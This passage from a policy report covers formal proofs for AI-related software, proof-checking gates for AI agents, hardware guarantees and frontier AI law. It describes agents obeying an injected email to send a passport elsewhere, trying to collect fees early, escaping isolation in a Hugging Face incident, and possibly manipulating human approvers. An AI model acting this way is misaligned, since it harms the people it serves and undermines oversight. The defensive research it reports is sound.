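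Two smaller parts of Anthropic's project came closer to seL4. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The team then ran over 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases and that the rest were known oddities. A proof alone would not have revealed these roughly 850 disagreements, because it only compares the interpreter with the formal description.

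The library proofs go further than the 2009 seL4 proof in one respect: they are about the compiled program, so they don't have to assume, as the seL4 proof did, that the compiler translated C into machine instructions correctly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for working on compiled programs. Another is that the same method works for code from many programming languages.

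However, such a proof applies only to the processor design it describes. Most servers use x86 processors, and the same library compiles to different instructions for x86. Leip calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V. In October 2026, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof covering a Linux program on 64-bit x86 from start to finish. They used leading AI models guided by human experts, and are still working towards a process that others can apply to new programs.

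### From crashes to security

In November 2026 a team at Google proved much more ambitious theorems about libsignal, the reference code for the encryption in the messaging app Signal, which many people depend on (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). Two people who start a conversation on Signal first agree on a secret key, and the software then keeps replacing that key as they exchange messages. The theorems include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means the conversation becomes private again some time after a theft.

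These properties concern what an attacker can learn, so the theorems have to describe the attacker as well as the code. They also apply to the unmodified machine code, here for AArch64 processors, which most phones use. A proof about an idealised version of the protocol would miss any mistakes programmers made when implementing it.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, which Lean's checker checked. People have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. A careful reviewer who managed 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours to read them, and this is for one component of one app.

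Proof mandates would need theorems like Signal's more often than theorems about crashes. The isolation claim, for example, is about what can pass between programs. The Signal result is good evidence that AI can prove statements of this type about real code if experts have written them down precisely.

### What a proof costs in tokens

The best public figure for the computing needed to produce a very large proof comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete machine-checkable proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, compared with 129 pages for the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Anthropic says Claude used about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes.

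This is about 460 tokens for each line that survived. At $25 per million output tokens, the whole proof would have cost $150,000, not counting the text the model had to read. If the library proofs used tokens at the same rate, a proof of 600,000 lines would cost about $7,000, or roughly 40 cents per instruction for a program of 18,000 instructions. The full 180 million lines would cost about $2 million. At $200,000 per person-year, the seL4 proof would cost $4 million today, or $460 per line of C. These rough estimates could be several times too high or too low. Proofs about machine code repeat the same patterns far more than a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does, but the team also had to pay for every failed attempt. Even so, a large developer could easily afford such proofs.

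Spending heavily on a proof does not guarantee that it will be finished. On the website of Fiducia, a programming-language project, a developer describes spending about $3,000 over four days on a Rocq proof that Claude never completed. Claude went through more than 3,000 rounds of writing a proof, running the checker and fixing the errors. It built a sensible structure of about 1,000 lines but left five of the supporting theorems unproved. The developer recalls an earlier warning from researchers about "sharp diminishing returns" on hard problems. A company facing a legal deadline could spend the same amount and have no reliable way to tell whether another $3,000 would be enough.

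Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem also failed, because the many agents working on it lost track of what the others had done. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of all the theorems still to be proved and how they depend on one another. An agent can pick any theorem on the map, assume the ones it depends on, and work on it without knowing the rest of the project. This splits a search into smaller searches, as Tegmark and Omohundro described, and lets a team finish sooner by adding more agents. This approach helps only if a person or an AI has found a good way to divide the problem.

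Smaller projects suggest how fast the human share of the work has fallen. In July 2025, engineers at a blockchain company spent four person-weeks proving by hand that any transaction accepted by its system can pay its fees. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* says that AI agents could now probably do more than 95 percent of that proof. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a project by Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, to verify the rules by which the programming language Move rejects unsafe uses of memory. Sergey and Claude wrote 39,000 lines in 27 working days, about four times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and filled in routine cases, while Sergey supplied the new ideas. The project used Claude models from early 2026, and by September a newer one was working on Fermat's Last Theorem with little human help.

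Repairing a proof may matter as much to regulators as producing the first one. Developers change their software constantly, and any change to the code can break its proof. When experts had to fix proofs by hand, developers tended to leave verified software unchanged. If an AI system can repair a proof overnight, a developer could supply a new proof with each update.

### Specifications as the remaining cost

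Tolmach and Klaus write that the bottleneck has moved from producing proofs to deciding what to prove, which involves specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have an AI model describe one of the company's software packages in formal language. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus count it as a success at finding bugs but not as proof that the code is correct, because the AI also chose the description.

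An AI system can draft a specification as fast as a proof. A checker can reject a bad proof, but somebody who knows what the software is for has to read the specification. The time needed to meet a proof mandate will therefore depend less and less on computing power and more on how many people can review specifications well.

For claims about the physical world, people must also read a world model, and the cost of this has hardly begun to fall. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme on this problem, Safeguarded AI. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme set out to build tools for experts to write world models and specifications, and AI systems to produce proofs against them. None of the large results of 2026 required a new model of the physical world, because processor manuals already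 state what each instruction does.

### Proving things about a neural network itself

All this progress concerns ordinary code. Neural networks are much harder to verify, and the successes have involved either networks far smaller than a modern language model or very narrow properties.

In an early success, Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) verified an experimental set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. One theorem established that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Each neuron has two states, one in which it passes on a positive number and one in which it replaces a negative number with zero. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network reduces to simple arithmetic. But 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations of states, so the prover has to rule out large groups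 of them at once.

Verification tools usually bound a network's output by tracking the range within which each number must lie. Suppose a tiny network copies its input *x* into two neurons and outputs the difference between them, which is always 0. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, a tool that tracks only ranges assigns each neuron the range −1 to 1 and computes a range of −2 to 2 for the difference, because it doesn't record that both neurons hold the same number. These errors grow from layer to layer. Splitting the input range into smaller pieces can restore precision, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

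Better ways of tracking ranges have let researchers prove theorems about much larger image classifiers. An annual competition for verification tools has included a network with about 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. The usual theorem there is that slight changes to the pixels of one picture do not change the label, but this does not establish how the network treats other pictures.

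The most careful attempt at proofs about the type of network behind today's language models is *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues. They trained very small networks to pick the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower limits on how often the networks get it right. With four numbers below 64, there are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. The researchers wanted shorter proofs that would still work when there are too many inputs to try. They shortened the proofs by working out how the network does the task and using that explanation in the proof.

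When a proof relies on an explanation of how a network works, the difficulty is in bounding the effects that the explanation leaves out. If 1,000 small unexplained effects each shift the network's output by up to 0.01 in either direction, in practice they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically around 0.3 or less. A proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push the same way, which would shift the output by 10. A bound that loose is usually useless. Larger networks have far more unexplained effects, and trying every input is infeasible for them because a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible versions.

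Better AI provers will not necessarily remove this obstacle. Wiles had already found a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and programmers generally know why their code works, but a trained network comes with no such explanation, and there may be no short one to find. According to Anthropic's list of contributors, Gross and Agrawal later worked on the proofs for the 123 libraries, but that project uses the network to write proofs, not as the subject of them.

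The software that surrounds a neural network is a more practical target. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure" on which AI runs. The methods of 2026 suit some of that infrastructure well. For example, a program that compares each outgoing connection with a list of permitted addresses can be small and can run as a single thread, like the programs in Anthropic's study.

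The software that runs a model across thousands of chips is harder to prove safe because many of its operations run at the same time. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a proof has to hold for every one. Provers have methods for handling many orders at once, but Anthropic's project avoided the problem by assuming a single thread. A regulator who wanted proofs soon would do best to start with the small programs that control what an AI system can access, and to ask developers to keep those programs simple enough to verify.

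## Checking the proof before the system may act

A proof mandate needs a gate that keeps a system from running or acting until a checker has accepted its proof. Engineers can build the gate into the software that installs programs, the chip that runs them, or the connection between an AI agent and its tools.

Necula's kernel checked packet filters at installation. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies the idea to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads to do a new kind of task. A skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs, such as reading files or opening network connections, and with evidence that its scripts use no others. When the agent's software starts, it rechecks this evidence, so it does not have to trust whoever supplied the skill. Metere proves nothing about the language model that reads the instructions.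 He assumes the model may request anything, so the software must also inspect every request the model makes while it works.

A gate inside the chip is harder to avoid, because all software has to run on some chip. But like a check at installation, it comes before anyone knows what inputs the program will receive, so the proof has to cover everything the program might do. Nobody can supply such a proof for today's leading AI systems, which are large neural networks.

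Tegmark and Omohundro's option for inscrutable systems, a check before each action, requires much less. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) develops this option in detail.

### A travel contract, step by step

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which works for the agency. The two sides sign a contract in formal language with three clauses that must hold at every moment:

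- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- The agent books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula can define a good hotel, so the parties agree on an "expert", here an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. Its recorded rating counts as the truth for the contract.

The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed environment whose software anyone can read. The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 fee for the agency, separate from the travel budget. The agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use one of five tools, which rate a hotel, book a room, download mail, send the passport and collect the fee.

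Before signing, both parties confirm that the Airlock is running the published software. They use remote attestation, in which the processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published version. If they match, it doesn't matter who owns the machine. Attestation doesn't show that the software is correct, so someone has to establish that separately.

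Every request must come with a proof. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, because an agent that chose its own statement could prove something irrelevant. In simplified form, the statement is:

∀*s* [View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*)] → [∃*s*′ D(*s*, *s*′) and ∀*s*′ (D(*s*, *s*′) → C(*s*′))]

Here *v* is what the agent can see, C means that all the clauses hold, and D is the tool's model, which lists the states that can occur while the tool runs. The condition covers every situation that fits what the agent sees and complies with the contract. From each such situation, the model must allow at least one outcome, and everything it allows must also comply.

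**An accepted request.** The expert has rated Hotel Aurora 8, and the agent has committed no money yet. It asks to book the Aurora for the first night at up to €900. The statement to be proved is that, whatever happens during this booking, total commitments stay at or below €2,000, the passport reaches nobody but the consulate, and every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7. Leaving aside outside events, the proof has two cases:

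1. The booking fails and the records stay as they were. The clauses held before, so they still hold.
2. The booking succeeds. Commitments rise from €0 to €900, which is below €2,000. The Aurora's rating of 8 is above 7. The booking tool sends the passport to nobody. All three clauses hold.

The checker accepts the proof and the Airlock makes the booking.

The agent had first tried to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, for €260, but the request was rejected. The price fit the budget, but the Belvedere had no recorded rating. The statement used for the Aurora was therefore false for the Belvedere, and a sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement. The agent then asked for a rating and got a 5. When it asked again, it got the same recorded 5.

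Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries, and the Airlock rejects the request because the recipient is not the consulate. The Airlock does not have to recognise the email as an attack or the Belvedere booking as a conflict of interest. The agent also tries to collect its fee while the visa is pending, but fails because it cannot prove that the job is done. Once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, it can prove this, and the Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family. So the contract also protects the agency from a client who refuses to pay.

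The formula requires the model to allow at least one outcome. This prevents the kind of empty theorem that Tolmach and Klaus described, in which an impossible condition makes anything provable. The proof must also cover every situation that fits the agent's view, so the gate is stricter when the agent knows less. An agent that knew only that commitments were between €800 and €1,000 could not book a €1,100 room, since the total might reach €2,100.

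### The two guarantees

A contract can also fail while the agent does nothing, because bills grow and deadlines pass. The Airlock therefore runs a control step between the agent's actions. Suppose an agent rents cloud computers on a budget of $100, its jobs cost up to $2 a minute, and shutting them down takes up to 5 minutes, so $10 must be kept in reserve for the shutdown. If the Airlock checks the bill every 10 minutes, it can leave the jobs running only if the bill is $70 or less, because a $70 bill could reach $90 by the next check and the shutdown could cost the last $10. If the bill is already $75 at a check, the Airlock stops the jobs at once.

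Checking a proof also takes time, so each proof has to allow for a stated number of control steps before the action begins. If the check takes longer than that, the request lapses.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two guarantees for this design:

- **Commitment.** From the moment the contract starts until it closes, every clause holds at every instant, including halfway through an action. This is true for any agent, however hostile, and any sequence of requests.
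- **Completion.** The contract ends in at most one of three ways. It never starts because the conditions for starting were not met, it pays out after a proof that the goal holds, or it terminates for an agreed reason, such as a refused visa, with a refund. If a contract with a deadline starts, payout or termination begins by the deadline, which for the trip is 30 days after signing.

Neither guarantee says that the family will get its holiday. The agent may fail to find a hotel, or a proof.

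The project's code repository contains the definitions, assumptions and proofs in Lean, and Lean's checker has confirmed that the guarantees follow from the assumptions. The checker cannot confirm that a particular Airlock or hotel satisfies those assumptions. Ciliberto and colleagues have not measured how often agents find their proofs in time or finish the job, and they call for a benchmark to measure both.

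### Connecting the records to real money

The proof for the budget program did not cover fees that the bank might add. Ciliberto and colleagues close this gap with a ledger and a condition on the bank. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction, it writes the maximum amount in the ledger, and it never removes the entry. The payment provider must keep all charges under that instruction, including fees, within the maximum. For each payment,

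amount charged ≤ limit given to the provider ≤ amount in the ledger.

The total charged is at most the total in the ledger, which the contract keeps at or below €2,000. The Airlock has to record each payment before its receipt arrives, because otherwise an agent could commit the same money twice in the meantime. The ledger also covers charges that arrive after the contract has closed.

Somebody has to make sure the condition on the bank holds. If a provider lets charges exceed their limit by 5 percent, the ledger entry for a €900 room has to be €945. It is harder to ensure that a hotel will keep a room. A contract can require a confirmation, but an authentic confirmation proves only who sent it, and keeping the room is still up to the hotel.

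Other risks remain even if every assumption holds. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but doesn't require their dates to match, will allow a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant could show the parties examples of bad outcomes that their draft would allow. A hotel might write its description to get a favorable judgment from the AI expert. If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sees. Enforceable contracts can also harm outsiders, for instance by helping two firms carry out a damaging agreement that neither would otherwise trust the other to keep. Somebody outside the contract has to decide which contracts to allow.

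### When a fixed rule is enough

Most guards for AI agents apply a fixed rule instead of requiring a proof each time. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that fixed rules can be needlessly strict. A rule that caps each night at €600 keeps the trip within €2,000, but it also forbids paying €900 for the first night and €500 for each of the other two, which totals €1,900.

This example does not show much, because a program that keeps a running total, like the budget program, would allow all three bookings. Every clause in the travel contract is a comparison that a short program can make. Proofs become necessary when no program can decide the question in general. Suppose an agent wants to run code it has just written, and the contract forbids deleting customer records. No fixed rule can correctly sort all possible programs into those that delete records and those that don't, but the agent may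 be able to prove that this one deletes none.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested the simpler approach in *LEANGUARD*. They wrote policies for shop, airline and telecom agents as 45 rules in Lean, and proved once that their rule-checking program, the guard, follows the formal meaning of those rules. The guard then applies the rules to each request. In simulated customer-service tasks with five small and medium-sized language models, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the guard and none with it. When the guard explained its refusals, the share of tasks completed fell from 72.7 percent to 70.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference.

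Sankar and colleagues also provide some evidence on how quickly a computer can find a proof for a single action. When the guard refuses a request because of a wrong value, a search program looks for a similar request that would comply and proves that it does. For example, if an agent has spent 60 of its 100 units and asks for 70 more, the program might propose 40. The program found a proved correction for 88 of 252 such refusals, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. The researchers ran this search on recorded refusals, and the live guard doesn't use it yet. The rules were simple, so the speed is little evidence of how quickly a computer could find proofs for code that an agent has written.

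A regulator could reasonably accept a fixed rule with a one-time proof for spending caps and lists of approved recipients. It would need to require a proof of each action only where no rule is enough to determine whether the action is allowed.

### Provable contracts and meta-contracts

Proof-Carrying Contracts are a detailed example of what Tegmark and Omohundro called provable contracts. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro describes these as a generalisation of smart contracts, the programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain. A smart contract must specify what it will do in every situation, whereas a provable contract sets only the constraints, and each participant chooses an action and proves that the action meets them.

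Omohundro wants such contracts partly to replace human approval, which he considers too slow for advanced AI. He also considers it dangerous for the people giving approval, since an AI system could bribe, blackmail or manipulate them. He would have humans write the rules in advance instead. His contracts can also bind many participants at once, for example in auctions or elections. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far covered one agent under one contract, and plan a second paper on several agents that share resources.

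The parties to the travel contract fix its terms when they sign, and a provable meta-contract would govern later changes. It might allow the budget to rise to €2,500 only if both parties sign the new version, and the Airlock would reject any other amendment. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest requiring contracts to obey local law and, at the highest level, a meta-contract that encodes "basic human values". A rule about signatures is easy to state precisely. Local law is much harder, and basic human values have none of the features that make a specification usable. The modest uses of meta-contracts look practical, and they matter for regulation because whoever can change the rules controls what the gate allows.

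### The chip that refuses unproved code

An Airlock controls only the agents that people put inside it. With Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant hardware, nobody could run a powerful system outside such a gate. They argue that the chip's rules would be like laws of physics to software.

Some of the parts exist. Processors with remote attestation are on the market, including AMD chips that Ciliberto and colleagues cite as a way to host an Airlock. Tegmark and Omohundro mention the protected areas that Apple and Intel build into their chips to store keys, and devices that erase their keys when sensors detect tampering. But they list the central pieces as unsolved research problems, including a mathematical theory of compliant hardware, sensors with provable accuracy, and a proof that a device would detect every physically possible attack. They also note that an attacker can easily switch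 off a device that disables itself when attacked.

The closest current work is on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second, general-purpose "guarantee processor", which monitors all the data and instructions entering and leaving the AI chip. The guarantee processor can report on what the chip does or, optionally, enforce rules about it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can make them.

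FlexHEGs are at an early stage. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, two funders gave the projects about $4 million in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early prototype that month. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still called them "conceptual hardware modules". IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that new hardware is worth building because the software-only alternative, cryptographic proofs, still takes far too much computation for AI.

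The rules proposed for FlexHEGs mostly concern quantities and permissions, such as how much computation a chip has done, how large a training dataset is, or whether the user has a licence. A chip can check these without a proof about the neural network. A first version would therefore be closer to Russell's starting point, where the hardware checks for a valid signature, than to a chip that requires proofs.

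US lawmakers are considering an even simpler measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told a sponsor of the bill that the company could track its chips, although the industry's association had called such tracking "potentially infeasible". The industry still disputes whether a chip can report its location, so a chip that checks proofs about its own software is probably years away at the ordinary pace of development.

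### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for an accepted proof to mean anything. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties write down each assumption, the evidence for it, who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails. The table does this for the travel contract, adapting their illustrative allocation of responsibility.

| Part | What must be true | Who answers for it | How a failure would show |
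|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs. | Its developers | A different checker rejects the same proof. |
| Airlock software | It writes the right statement and runs exactly the request it checked. | The Airlock's provider | The log contains an action with no matching proof. |
| Chip | It runs the software named in its signed statement. | The chipmaker, and the host who guards the machine | Inspectors find signs of tampering, or the machine's results don't fit the software. |
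| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock. | The Airlock's provider | Something happens that the log cannot account for. |
| Tool models | They include everything that each tool might do. | Whoever supplies the tool | A tool produces a result that its model ruled out. |
| Outside services | The bank respects payment limits and the hotel keeps its rooms. | The bank and the hotel | The bank statement differs from the ledger, or the room is gone. |
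| Expert | Its ratings match what the parties mean by a good hotel. | Both parties, who chose it | The family arrives at a bad hotel with a rating of 8. |
| Contract | The clauses say what the parties want. | Both parties | The trip satisfies every clause and is still useless. |

The main attraction of the design is that the agent is not on this list. The same safeguards work for any agent, so a company can replace its AI model without a new safety argument. However, the design only works if the agent is actually isolated. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a channel that the company had not meant to give them. If an Airlock had a similar gap, the guarantee would be worthless even though every proof was valid.

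An agreement about who is responsible for a part is also not evidence that the part works. If a bank promises to refund excess charges, the family can claim compensation, but the theorem assumes that those charges never happen.

A proof can be valid even when its model of a tool is wrong. Suppose the booking tool's model omits a €25 fee. The proof for the Aurora remains valid and the ledger shows €900, but the bank takes €925. Comparing the ledger with the bank statement reveals the error, but only after the money has gone. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a contract could make this comparison automatically and pay a refund from money set aside. A refund can correct a wrong fee but not a leaked passport or a dangerous strand of DNA, so the most careful testing should go into the models of tools whose effects nobody can reverse.

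**A faulty checker.** A single checker gives no sign when it accepts a bad proof, so the remedy is to use several. Lean hosts independently written versions of its checker, in several programming languages, so disagreements reveal errors. If the Airlock requires all of them to accept a proof, one sound checker is enough to block a false proof. Running several checkers takes little work compared with finding the proof, and a mandate could require it. It doesn't protect against a badly written contract, because every checker would test the proof against the same flawed contract.

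**Hardware that misreports** is the hardest failure to notice, because the log and the attestation both come from the machine itself. Evidence has to come from outside the machine, such as from a physical inspection or a second machine that repeats the computation. The FlexHEG design allows different manufacturers to make the processor and its enclosure, so that one dishonest company would not control both. Until researchers solve the problems that Tegmark and Omohundro list, confidence in the hardware will depend on engineering tests and guarded buildings.

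**Useful actions blocked for lack of a proof.** The agent sees a refusal at once but can't tell from it whether the action was dangerous or merely unproved. Sankar and colleagues measured how much useful work can be lost this way in a second set of tests, which included deliberate attacks. They let the agents read data but not change anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9 percent of the time, down from 57.9 percent, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 percent to 12.5 percent. Most of that loss came from forbidding all changes. In the telecom tests, where the harmless tasks required no changes, the success rate stayed the same. Other requests were blocked because they used tools too general for the guard to model, such as running arbitrary commands on a computer. These made up about 13 percent of the requests it stopped in the attack tests. Programmers use such tools constantly,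 and an agent that writes software is of little use without them.

A gate that refuses everything would satisfy every safety theorem in this section. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore want any evaluation to report completed tasks alongside violations and refusals. A regulator who tests such gates should ask for the same figures.

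## Writing the requirement into law

Current AI laws require documents, tests and reports from developers, so a legislature would have to add a new provision to require gates of this kind.

### What frontier AI law requires in 2026

California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes, in one of a few listed ways such as helping to make a biological weapon, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. These large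 developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

SB 53 does not require formal proofs, but it could make a voluntary promise to produce one binding. A large developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promised a machine-checkable proof for some program, the state could fine the company for failing to produce it. However, the company could drop the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

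The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since started to build one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two California laws on independent auditors, signed in September 2026, and an Illinois law that requires yearly outside audits of major developers. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the California laws cover, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). They will assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could accept a safety proof as evidence,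 but companies don't have to provide one.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The paper also discusses how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. A framework that names a program and the exact property it must have would be much easier to verify than one that describes good intentions.

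The European Union's AI Act also relies on tests and documents. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have backed a delay to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

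The US federal Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is voluntary for developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order sets up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks the participating developer for access to it up to 30 days before the first outside partners.

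Several bills in Congress would go further. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes one that would force developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would let the government block a release, subject to challenge in federal court. The House's FRONTIER Act would require published frameworks and incident reports. It would also require continuing assessments of the very largest developers by licensed verification organisations, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a duty to supply a formal proof. By mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee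 this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would still leave room for such a duty. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks. Those rules could demand proofs for particular programs, although the summary calls the rulemaking power "narrow" and a company might challenge them in court. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants the bill to cover model containment, after the attack on Hugging Face. A proof requirement would fit best in the containment rules, because isolation is one of the properties developers can state precisely.

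### Aviation, computer security and railways

Regulators in some older industries already accept formal proofs, often in place of other work.

**In aviation, proof is optional.** Makers of aircraft software usually follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires more rigorous reviews and tests when a failure would be worse. Its 2011 formal-methods supplement, DO-333, lets a manufacturer replace some of those reviews and tests with proofs. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and the manufacturer must justify every assumption. Some tests on the real flight computer are still required. Airbus was using proofs before DO-333. In 2003, the analysis tool Astrée proved in about 80 minutes that the A340's main flight-control program, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors such as reading outside an array. For the A380, Airbus replaced tests of some individual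 routines with proofs that they met their specifications.

**In computer security, proof is compulsory for the top grades.** The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven assurance levels. The first five require no formal proof. At the highest, EAL7, the maker must describe the security policy, the product's behaviour and its main design in formal language, and prove that these descriptions agree. The proof does not have to cover the code, so the seL4 proof, which does, went further than EAL7 requires. The few products that have reached this level include data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction and are a hardware version of the isolation claim. Makers have to seek EAL7 only if a customer insists on it.

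**Proof has been close to compulsory on railways.** EN 50128, for many years the European standard for railway software, "highly recommended" formal methods for the most critical programs, and suppliers who didn't use them had to justify their alternative. On line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains, engineers wrote the specification of the safety-critical software in a formal language called B. They refined it in steps into about 86,000 lines of code, proving each time that the more detailed version still satisfied the previous one. The nearly 28,000 small proofs replaced the tests of individual modules. They covered the software but not the track or the trains. For suppliers who don't work this way, the Paris operator RATP built a tool that translates finished code into a formal language, so that RATP's engineers can do the proofs themselves.

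These programs have narrow purposes, and specialists had spent decades working out what they must do. The precedents therefore support requiring proofs about the programs that control an AI system much better than they support requiring proofs about the system itself. Airbus and the Paris engineers could drop some tests if they supplied a proof. An AI law could introduce its requirement in a similar way, for example by first offering a shorter audit for any control program with an accepted proof.

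### Which developers, and how much risk

A proof mandate puts the burden on the developer, so the law has to say which developers it covers. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Omohundro points out that companies can distil large models into small ones that run on a phone. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 because, according to Xinhua, it set standards by model size and gave too little weight to whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

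A better trigger for a proof mandate is what the system can do to the outside world. An agent that only reads public web pages might need no proof. One that can move money, order DNA or run code on other people's computers would need a proof about the program that limits those actions. The vetoed bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called this technically infeasible, and the legislature left it out of SB 53. Critics could fairly make the same objection to a duty to prove things about a whole neural network, but it would be a weaker objection to requiring proofs about small control programs, given what AI provers did in 2026.

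The law also has to specify how much risk is acceptable. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026), licensed verifiers would assess whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Lawmakers could make such a phrase precise by setting a numerical limit on how often harm may occur. Aviation authorities, for example, expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

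Testing cannot establish a limit that strict. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). This falls to 5 percent when λ*T* is about 3, so 95 percent confidence in a rate below one per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. For this reason, DO-178C does not assign software a failure rate and instead regulates how engineers develop and check it.

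Showing from operating experience that a system meets a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years of operation without an incident. A proof can remove the risk that a program departs from its specification, but the rest of the risk estimate comes from a world model. The law would also have to specify whether the limit applies to each company or to all companies together. If 20 companies are each allowed one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the public could face one every 500 years on average.

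### A proof inside a safety case

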